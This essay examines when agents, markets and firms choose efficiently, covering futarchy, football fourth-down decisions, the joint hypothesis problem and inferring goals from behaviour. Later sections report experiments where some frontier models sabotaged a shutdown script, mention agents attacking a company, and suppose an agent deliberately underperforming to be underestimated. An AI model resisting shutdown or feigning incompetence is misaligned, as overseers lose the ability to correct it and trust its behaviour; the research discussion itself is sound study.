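The Arbital entry concedes that nobody knows how to spend $100 million on a market and get back a design for a thorium reactor at least as good as any that a person could suggest beforehand. Its closest example is chess, where an ordinary player should trust a strong program's moves even when they look strange. The entry doesn't extend this to the best human players, who might sometimes find a better move if they had hours to think. Engines have improved since then. Stockfish, one of the strongest, is now rated around 3,600, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Engines are rated on games against each other, so the two scales aren't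 strictly comparable, but a gap of 700 points would normally mean that the weaker player scores less than 2%. Even so, a superhuman engine can still blunder, at least when it has little time to search, as Leela did when it made a rook move that allowed checkmate. Chess also has fixed rules, a known goal and a short list of legal moves, and few real decisions have all of these.

### Markets that choose actions

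Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to make decisions, an idea he dates to 25 April 1996 in *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026). He calls these decision markets, and a government that relied on them a "futarchy". In a futarchy, citizens would vote on what they want, traders would bet on which policies would achieve it, and the government would follow the prices.

The method needs two prices for each decision. In *Futarchy*, Hanson suggests getting them from "called-off bets". Suppose a city is considering a tram line. If the city builds the line, one contract pays according to the city's average income in ten years; otherwise, buyers get their money back. A second contract pays on the same basis if the city doesn't build the line, and refunds buyers if it does. If the prices imply an income of $52,000 with the line and $50,000 without it, the city builds it.

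The tram line may not be the cause of the $2,000 difference, because a city may be more likely to build one when it is already doing well. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this to research on vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. A market in which people bet on deaths among those with high levels would correctly predict few deaths, but that prediction would be a bad reason to take supplements.

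Decisions can also reveal private information about the people who make them. Suppose a company's shares will each be worth $300 if its chief executive stays, and replacing the chief executive would itself add $10. There is a 20% chance that the company's chair is determined to ruin the chief executive. A hostile chair will certainly fire the chief executive, then lower the value of each share by $60 in other ways. Any other chair has a 25% chance of firing the chief executive. Half of all firings therefore come from a hostile chair, so the share price given a firing is $310 − 0.5 × $60 = $280. Comparing this with the $300 price if the chief executive stays suggests that the firing lowers the value of each share by $20, when it actually adds $10.

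### When prices make the decision

The chair's motives would no longer matter if the company promised to follow the prices. But Dynomight argues that traders would still have a reason to bid more or less than the effect they expect, and illustrates this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When the market closes, the organiser tosses the coin whose contract has the higher price and pays holders of that contract $1 if it lands heads. Buyers of the other contract get a refund.

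If everyone will learn the truth about B before the market closes, a contract on B is worth almost $1 from the start. If B turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse and its buyers will get their money back. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, Bolton Bailey tried this on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, and traders bid B up to 90%.

The early prices were a poor guide, but nobody had to act on them. By the close, traders know what B is, and tossing the coin with the more expensive contract gives heads 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84% of the time. The market leads to bad choices if the decision may have to be made before the news arrives. In another version, each day brings an equal chance that the market closes or that everyone learns what B is. Until then, the contract on B costs about 74 cents. If the close comes first, the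 organiser tosses B, although A has a slightly better chance of landing heads. The mistake would be bigger if B had only a 45% chance of being the heads coin, because its contract would still cost about 62 cents, more than A's.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that these prices are biased, but says the bias arises only when information arrives after traders set a price and before the decision is made. He proposes announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, and letting people with the decision-makers' information trade too. If the timing is uncertain, a new market could open before each possible decision, with "wait" as an option. These remedies work for the coin games, but are less certain to work when insiders know something important, because a large insider may prefer to hide it, as in Laffont and Maskin's model.

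Refunds create another problem, even without late news. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that a market that always picks the action with the best forecast can fail to reward honesty. Suppose a foundation will fund whichever of two projects has the higher price in Hanson's market maker, with w = $1,000. Project A's price implies a 50% chance of success and project B's implies 85%. The last trader knows that the true chances are 80% and 90%.

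| The trader's choice | Project funded | Trader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A to 80% and B to 90% | B | $11 |
| Raise A to 80% and lower B to 79% | A | $193 |

The trader makes more by getting the worse project funded, because the market had underrated it by more. The false bet against B costs the trader nothing, since the foundation never funds B and the market refunds the bet. Competition helps here only if another trader knows the truth and has time to act, in which case that trader could earn about $43 by raising B back to 90%.

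The known solution is to give every action some chance. The foundation could fund the project with the higher price 95% of the time and the other project 5% of the time, and divide each payout by the probability of the choice it made. Honest bets on both projects would then earn the trader about $204 on average, and the false bet on B would reduce this to about $161. But one time in twenty, the foundation would knowingly fund the project with the 80% chance instead of the one with the 90% chance. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies this as a source of inefficiency in such markets.

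A decision market can also only compare actions somebody has listed. Traders might correctly pick the best of ten reactor designs but never consider an eleventh that an engineer would have suggested.

A single agent doesn't need incentives to be honest with itself, but it can still mistake a correlation for a causal effect. A model trained on hospital records may correctly predict that patients in intensive care are more likely to die than other patients, but concluding that intensive care kills them would be a dangerous mistake. To correct it, the agent needs experiments or an understanding of how doctors decide which patients to send there, not just more accurate predictions of the same kind.

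### Results from working systems

In spring 2025, the blockchain network Optimism had a play-money market and its usual grants council each pick five of 22 projects to receive 100,000 of its tokens each. The aim was to increase deposits on a group of related blockchains over 84 days. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, deposits grew by about $32.5 million more in the market's picks than in the council's. But the market and the council agreed on two projects, and most of the difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. The market also picked the worst performer among the selected projects. A community member objected that the council had received little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council was free to ask for its usual applications.

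The forecasts were poor. Traders expected the market's five winners to add $239 million in total, and one commenter put the actual figure at about $31 million. Traders expected their first choice, Rocket Pool, to add $59 million, but it added nothing. They had no real money to lose, and people connected to a project could bid up its price to help it win a grant.

Even accurate forecasts might have led to grants for the wrong projects. Traders estimated how much each project would grow with a grant, but no second market estimated how much it would grow without one. A project that was going to add $47 million anyway would therefore rank above one that would add $40 million with a grant and nothing without it. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and just below the cut-off for a grant. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer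 statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for each project's earlier growth. With only five grants, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

Selection distorted a smaller trial too. The company Kleros had traders predict how Clément Lesaege, one of its founders, would rate films if he watched them. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* acknowledges that he is more likely to watch films he expects to like. The market came closest on the one film he picked himself, which it priced at 61 and he rated 76. For the next session, he chose the list of candidates.

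By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, which are organisations that token holders run through software, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. One of them, MetaDAO, makes all its decisions this way, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*. Its decisions have included hiring Hanson as a paid adviser. People are clearly willing to use decision markets, but this isn't evidence that the markets choose well, because nobody knows what the rejected proposals would have done.

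### Teams and factories that keep making mistakes

Professional sport should be a good place to see whether competition makes choices efficient. In American football, a team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it fails, the other team takes over at that spot. So on fourth down, teams usually kick, either for three points or to make their opponents start farther back.

Romer (2006), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, tested whether teams are wise to try so rarely to advance on fourth down, using play-by-play records from three National Football League seasons. He used dynamic programming, which calculates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. He looked only at first quarters, when the score and the clock matter least. Because such attempts were so rare, he estimated their chances of success from similar plays on third down.

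Suppose a team on fourth down is two yards from the goal line. A kick is almost certain to score 3 points. An attempt at a touchdown has about a 3/7 chance of scoring 7, which also averages 3. But a failed attempt leaves the opponents with the ball next to their own goal line, a much worse position than they would have after a score, so the attempt is better overall. It raises the chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for a single play, yet every team in Romer's sample kicked in this situation. By Romer's analysis, trying to advance was the better choice on 1,068 fourth downs, and teams kicked on 959 of them. On the 1,604 fourth downs where kicking was better, teams tried to advance only nine times. Romer put the total loss at about one win every three seasons.

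Some people doubted the size of the error. Adams, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, argued in 2008, partly from games simulated with the video game Madden NFL 07, that Romer hadn't established that teams kick too often. In Scientific American, the football analyst Aaron Schatz said that defences would adapt if teams tried to advance more often. But *What was lost?*, a later study that compared similar fourth downs, also found that teams were too cautious, which lost them roughly 0.4 wins a season. According to the study, there was no known evidence that coaches had changed their decisions after Romer's paper. Coaches have become much bolder since about 2018, more than a decade after the paper came out.

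Bettors who knew that coaches kicked too often couldn't correct the error by betting. Bookmakers set odds based on how coaches actually play, so the odds on a game can be efficient even if both coaches are making this error. A team that kicked less couldn't simply join the league, and existing coaches may keep kicking because they could get more blame for trying to advance and failing than for kicking and losing.

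Ordinary companies can miss much larger gains. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and four colleagues gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile companies and compared them with other plants. The consultants introduced standard practices, such as recording defects, servicing machines on schedule and keeping track of stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, and profits rose by an estimated $300,000 or so a year per plant. At market prices, the consulting would have paid for itself in roughly a year. These figures are uncertain because the experiment involved only 20 plants.

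Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others hadn't believed they would be profitable. Competition hadn't forced the badly run companies to close, partly because owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with a plant, which kept well-run companies from expanding fast enough to replace them.

### Corporations and superintelligence

Arbital cites such mistakes to argue that corporations are not superintelligences, in response to people who say that they already are and that they pose as great a threat as AI. If economic theory did predict that companies choose efficiently, the entry adds, anyone could get the best nuclear plant design people can imagine by offering a company the right contract.

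The evidence from football and textiles supports the claim that organisations aren't instrumentally efficient. To conclude that corporations aren't superintelligent, Yudkowsky also needs the disputed premise that every superintelligence is efficient. Only the converse appears in the entry's opening, that an agent that is efficient in every domain is almost surely superintelligent.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was the commenter who had seen few arguments that rest on efficiency. He might accept that corporations aren't superintelligences on this definition, but he didn't think this mattered for the comparison with AI. He thought people could ask how to align an organisation with human values much as they ask how to align an AI, and that many solutions for AI would also apply to organisations. He also thought people reason better about AI if they picture an idealised corporation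 instead of an idealised human. He considered AI the much more important problem, but not because corporations are inefficient. In his own work, he was willing to start by assuming an AI that is efficient only relative to an average college graduate.

Yudkowsky answered that efficiency helps distinguish important superintelligences from much weaker things such as corporations. He also said an AI that isn't efficient in any domain isn't relevant, since it can't even play superhuman chess. This second claim is too strong if efficiency means making no mistakes that people can predict, because Leela plays superhuman chess even though it misjudges some positions in ways a novice can correct. The claim is more plausible if efficiency means only that ordinary players can't find better moves.

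The difference between corporations and efficient agents matters to anyone who hopes to stop a dangerous system. Rivals and regulators can base their plans on a company's known mistakes, but people facing an efficient agent couldn't count on finding any.

### Markets without a single goal

The definition of instrumental efficiency compares plans by the agent's own preferences, so it assumes that those preferences are consistent. *If Anyone Builds It* supports this assumption with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, the theorem implies that an agent that doesn't waste its opportunities acts as if it had a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. But the theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two options.

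John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that markets violate this assumption without being exploitable. Suppose Ann and Carl share a holiday booking and change it only if neither of them objects. Ann prefers the seaside and Carl prefers the mountains, so they keep whichever they have already booked. A utility function that described this behavior would have to rate the two equally, so a $10 discount on either would make the pair switch to it. But Ann still won't give up the seaside for a $10 discount on the mountains, so no single utility function describes the pair.

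Nobody can exploit them, though. Each change they accept leaves both at least as well off, so no series of changes can leave them worse off than when they started. A market works in much the same way, since people trade only when both sides expect to gain. A market's behavior also depends on who has the money, so two markets with the same goods and people can have different prices if different people got rich earlier.

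Wentworth and David Lorell's later *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) gives a reason to expect such systems to develop a single goal after all. Suppose Ann and Carl are equally likely to get one of two offers. One would lower Ann's happiness by 1 unit and raise Carl's by 3, and the other would do the reverse. Without an agreement, they will refuse whichever offer comes. If they agree beforehand to accept either, each gains (3 − 1)/2 = 1 unit on average. After enough agreements of this kind, they would act like one person who wants to increase their total happiness. This requires them to foresee the offers and keep their promises. A group that can't do that may have no preferences that rank X and Y, so an observer who sees it choose X over Y can't conclude that X is better by the group's own preferences.

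## Telling an agent's errors from goals the observer does not know

An observer who calls an agent's choice a mistake is assuming something about what the agent wants. Similarly, economists can't call a price wrong without assuming what return investors require.

### Small companies and the joint hypothesis problem

In 1981, Rolf Banz reported that shares in small companies had earned higher average returns than the capital asset pricing model could explain. Suppose small companies return 12% a year and the model puts the required return at 9%. Investors may have priced these shares too low, or the extra three points may be fair compensation for a risk that the model leaves out, such as the chance that many small companies fail together in a recession. If the true required return is 12%, the abnormal return is zero and the prices were right.

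Every test of market efficiency also tests a theory of required returns, so a failed test doesn't show which of the two is wrong. This is called the joint hypothesis problem. *My Life in Finance* concludes that "market efficiency per se is not testable". Almost all theories of required returns also assume that prices are efficient, so testing those theories means testing efficiency too.

Fama and French responded in 1993 with a model that treats company size and the value effect as sources of risk. Fama admits that they built it to fit the data. He considers three explanations for the value effect: an unidentified risk, investors who overreact to recent results, and investors who like owning fast-growing companies. He objects that the overreaction explanation requires investors never to learn from their mistakes. But he also finds the evidence about the nature of the risk unconvincing, and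 says we may never know how much each explanation contributes.

Researchers can reduce the problem by looking at very short periods. If a share jumps 5% on the day of a takeover bid, it hardly matters whether investors require a return of 5% or 10% a year, because the difference is only about 0.02% a day. Over five years, the same difference compounds to more than 25%. Researchers can therefore use a one-day test to measure how fast a price reacts, but not to determine whether the price was right before or after the news.

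Another method is to compare two assets that make identical payments. Under every theory, both should earn the same return, so a gap between their prices is a mispricing. For example, identical German bond contracts traded at different prices in London and Frankfurt. Such pairs are rare, and some turn out not to be identical once lending fees are counted, as with Palm shares.

### When an odd choice is a mistake

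*If Anyone Builds It* uses pizza to illustrate the same problem for agents. Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, and Bob has the opposite tastes. If both end up with pineapple, only Alice has made a mistake. An observer who doesn't know their tastes can't tell which of them chose badly.

Estimates are easier to judge, since an observer can compare them with what happened. But this comparison reveals errors in the agent's beliefs only if the agent reports its estimates honestly. An agent that wants a city to build a dam might deliberately understate the cost. Its reported estimates would then be predictably too low, even if its beliefs were not.

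An odd action is stronger evidence of a hidden goal when the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that an agent has a hidden goal that always makes it choose a certain odd action. Suppose also that, without this goal, it chooses the action by mistake 1% of the time. After seeing the action once, an observer should put the chance of a hidden goal at about 9%. If the agent makes this mistake only 0.01% of the time, the chance is about 91%.

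Repetition of an odd action is also evidence of a hidden goal, but only if the agent's mistakes are independent. In the example with a 1% error rate, seeing the odd action twice would raise the chance of a hidden goal to about 91%. If the agent has a fixed flaw that produces the same mistake every time, the second sighting is no further evidence of a goal.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

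*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that observers can't separate an agent's goals from its irrationality using its behaviour alone, however long they watch. The paper describes an agent with two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. The planner p turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

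For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. One such planner always outputs the observed behaviour, whatever the reward function is. Someone who sees a man drink coffee every morning could therefore claim that he hates coffee but is very bad at avoiding it.

A scientist would normally reject such a claim in favour of a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations do very well:

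- The agent wants nothing, and its planner is just a description of what it does.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and always picks the action it wants most at that moment.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always picks the action it wants least.

Every explanation has to reproduce the agent's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a little to that program. A realistic explanation of a person would need far more detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what the person will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore argue that the realistic explanation is longer, though they can't prove this without a formal definition of "realistic". Their results also depend on the programming language, since an oddly designed language could make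 any explanation short.

An explanation can even reverse the agent's goals. Suppose a warehouse robot can do three things with a parcel.

| Action | Reward R | Reward −R |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver it | 1 | −1 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |
| Smash it | −1 | 1 |

A warehouse robot that delivers a parcel could be a perfect planner that picks the action with the highest reward under R. It could also be a perfectly perverse planner that picks the action with the lowest reward under −R. These are the same action, so the two robots will behave alike in every warehouse. The second explanation is longer by only a couple of minus signs, so a preference for simplicity hardly helps to tell them apart. Training that rewards only deliveries can't separate them either.

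The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the robot achieve its goals, because an assistant that believed the second explanation would smash the parcels.

People often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions", which are assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. One such assumption is that an agent is efficient. It rules out the perverse planner, so the observer only has to work out what the agent wants. But an observer who infers an agent's goals this way can't then use the same behaviour as evidence that the agent is efficient.

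### Assumptions that narrow the choice

An observer who assumes that an agent plans well can learn more about its goals by seeing it in different situations. A driver who crosses a bridge every morning may want to get to work or enjoy the view. If the bridge closes and she takes a tunnel, she probably wants to get to work. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer who can freely change what the agent's actions lead to needs only a few experiments to learn as much about its goals as is theoretically possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two sufficiently different environments are typically enough, given a particular model of how the agent decides.

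Financial economists also check whether known patterns appear in new settings. Fama and French found similar size and value effects in American data going back to 1927 and in other countries. This makes the effects less likely to be flukes, but it doesn't show whether they come from risk or mispricing, since investors everywhere may face the same risk or share the same bias.

An agent that makes some mistakes can reveal more about its goals than a perfect one. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculate what behaviour reveals under the standard models of how agents choose. If an agent always takes the best option, the observer usually can't tell how it ranks the others. Suppose instead that an agent values three options at 2, 1 and 0, and chooses each with probability proportional to e raised to its value. It will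 choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, and these frequencies reveal the whole ranking.

Uncertainty can help in a similar way, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021). Suppose a medical AI recommends treatment whenever a patient has more than a 10% chance of being ill. This rule makes sense if missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, but an observer who doesn't know that may mistake it for a bias towards overdiagnosis, since many of the people treated will be healthy. An observer who saw only patients who were certainly ill or certainly healthy could not learn how bad the AI considers each mistake, because it would make the same recommendations however it weighed them.

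These methods can fail if the observer's model of the agent is slightly wrong. An agent that refuses to wait a year for a better battery may be impatient, or may not care much about batteries. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about an agent's patience, or about the effects of its actions, can lead to a badly wrong conclusion about its goals. This is a worst-case result, so most goals might not mislead the observer this badly. The observer may also not know what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that in that case, even if the agent is competent, its past behaviour only lets the observer predict a range of things it might do in a new environment.

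Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, assume that agents make typical human mistakes. Their simulated agents may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. They may also give in to temptation. For example, a person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

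In one of their examples, an agent sets out on the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If it had wanted doughnuts from the start, it could have gone to a nearer branch. It most likely wanted to eat at the café and gave in to temptation, and people who judged the same example agreed. In another example, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, but the program still estimated a 59% probability that it preferred the café. A program that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

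This approach works for people because psychologists have studied human biases for decades. An AI system may make very different mistakes, and an observer who assumes its mistakes are human ones may attribute goals to it that it doesn't have. Economists who explain the value effect by overreaction have an advantage here, since they can test in a laboratory whether people overreact.

### Looking inside the agent

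Economists can learn something about motives from trading records, as McLean and Pontiff did with short-sellers. With an AI system, researchers can also examine the computation that produced each action.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, as it moved around a grid towards a goal square. In one version, it needed a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. It may have mistakenly treated the key as necessary, or it may have treated collecting the key as a goal.

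Arghal and colleagues then used probes, small programs trained to read particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the model's planned moves, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with both. But the probes were trained to detect locations and plans, not desires, so they don't explain why the model went for the key.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate three causes of failure in one model: a wrong belief about the grid, an odd preference, and a failure to act on either. In three of the paper's examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway. A false belief doesn't explain this, and it is hard to think of a goal that would.

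Okcu and colleagues also estimated how much value the model's actions lost compared with the best action given its beliefs. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. But to calculate this, they had to infer the model's values from its choices, assuming that it chose better outcomes more often. In new situations, the inferred values predicted only 45% of the actions it took after reasoning, when a random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Evidence from inside the model therefore still depended on an assumption about how goals lead to actions. They acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

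Chatbots are even harder to interpret. People can predict what a dog will do near unattended food because they know what dogs want. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers are often unsure of both the beliefs and the goals of language models. If a chatbot contradicts itself, there may be no action to show which statement it believes. The paper suggests studying systems that also act, such as coding agents, because their actions can contradict their words.

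### Self-preservation or a misread instruction

In 2025, researchers disagreed about why some language models had resisted shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had given models a series of simple problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that in more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown and carried on working.

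The models may have been protecting themselves, or they may have thought finishing the problems was their most important instruction. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and favoured the second explanation. When the researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Palisade's results were more mixed. Its 2025 post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* found that clearer instructions reduced resistance, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted when told that allowing shutdown came before "literally any other instruction". Models were also less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), an instruction in the user's message cut resistance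 to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but had much less effect on Grok 4.

These experiments work somewhat like a short event window. A model's other goals probably stay the same when researchers change one sentence, so the researchers can measure the sentence's effect without knowing those goals. If the change ends the resistance, the model did not put survival above everything else in that test. But it may have a weaker preference for staying on that a clear instruction overrides, or it may have obeyed because it suspected a test.

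A system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running until it achieves that goal, so resisting shutdown to finish a task isn't necessarily a misreading, either. Shutting the models down after the last problem would test self-preservation better, because the task would no longer give them a reason to resist.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, faced a similar question in August 2026 when it tried to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

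### Consistent and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a system's errors into a consistent part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a robot arm has to put cups on a mark. It puts them 3 cm too far left on average (the bias), with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The average squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Variance accounts for 16 of this, or 64%, and the paper calls this share "error-incoherence". A system whose errors are mostly bias seems to be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose errors are mostly variance is more like a factory that has accidents.

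The paper tests the idea that more intelligent systems behave less consistently. In an artificial environment, variance came to account for most of the error as models grew larger. If very capable systems follow the same pattern, their failures may be harmful and still hard to predict.

The size of the bias depends on where the observer thinks the target is. If the arm was aiming 3 cm further left, its bias is zero and the observer has mistaken an aim for an error. The variance is 16 in either case, so the observer can measure it without knowing the target. Random errors are therefore better evidence of a mistake than consistent ones, unless the agent has a reason to be unpredictable, as a poker player does. A consistent error need not come from a goal, since even a scale, which has no goals, can always read 1% too heavy.

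### Whether anyone could refute efficiency

If an observer allows every possible goal, nobody can refute the claim that an agent chooses efficiently. In one of the absurd explanations Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the agent's goal is to do exactly what it does, which every agent achieves perfectly. To test the claim, an observer must list plausible goals in advance, much as someone testing whether prices are efficient needs a theory of required returns.

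An observer who can list the goals an agent might have can sometimes identify a mistake without knowing which goal the agent has. Suppose a shipping agent might care about cost, speed, emissions or any mixture of them. It sends a parcel by a route that costs $30, takes three days and emits 10 kg of carbon dioxide. The observer knows of another route that costs $20, takes two days and emits 5 kg. Unless the observer is wrong about the second route, the agent has made a mistake, however it weighs the three.

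A defender of the agent could reply that the agent also wants to support a particular haulier. If so, it should favour that haulier on other routes too, which the observer can check. If the defender invents a new goal after every apparent mistake and never predicts anything from it, the observer can no longer use the claim of efficiency to predict what the agent will do.

A sure loss is the clearest sign of inefficiency. If Anyone Builds It roughly defines inefficiency as spending money for nothing or passing up free money, where "money" can mean any resource. Its example is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they must be sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch them for a tiny price and the fox refuses. If he wants the grapes, he should pay the rabbit, and if he doesn't, he shouldn't have spent energy jumping. The observer doesn't need to know whether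 the fox wants the grapes, but must assume that he didn't learn anything about them from jumping.

An agent that pays $1 to swap an apple for a pear, $1 to swap the pear for a plum and $1 to swap the plum for the original apple has lost $3 for nothing. A forecaster is also sure to lose money if he pays a total of $1.10 for two contracts, one that pays $1 if an event happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. An observer can recognise these errors without a full theory of what the agent wants, just as he can recognise a pricing error when identical assets trade at different prices.

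Sure losses can refute the claim that an agent is efficient, but an agent can avoid them and still choose badly. One that never trades will never lose money by trading, but it may miss many good opportunities, and an observer has to know its goals to identify them. The perverse robot also avoids sure losses, because it behaves exactly like the perfect one.

Even a sure loss may be deliberate. An agent that wants people to underestimate it could waste $3 in front of them to look incompetent. An observer who finds this plausible has to add being underestimated to the list of the agent's possible goals, and the $3 loss then no longer refutes efficiency. A loss would still be evidence against efficiency if the agent had no reason to think anyone would ever find out.
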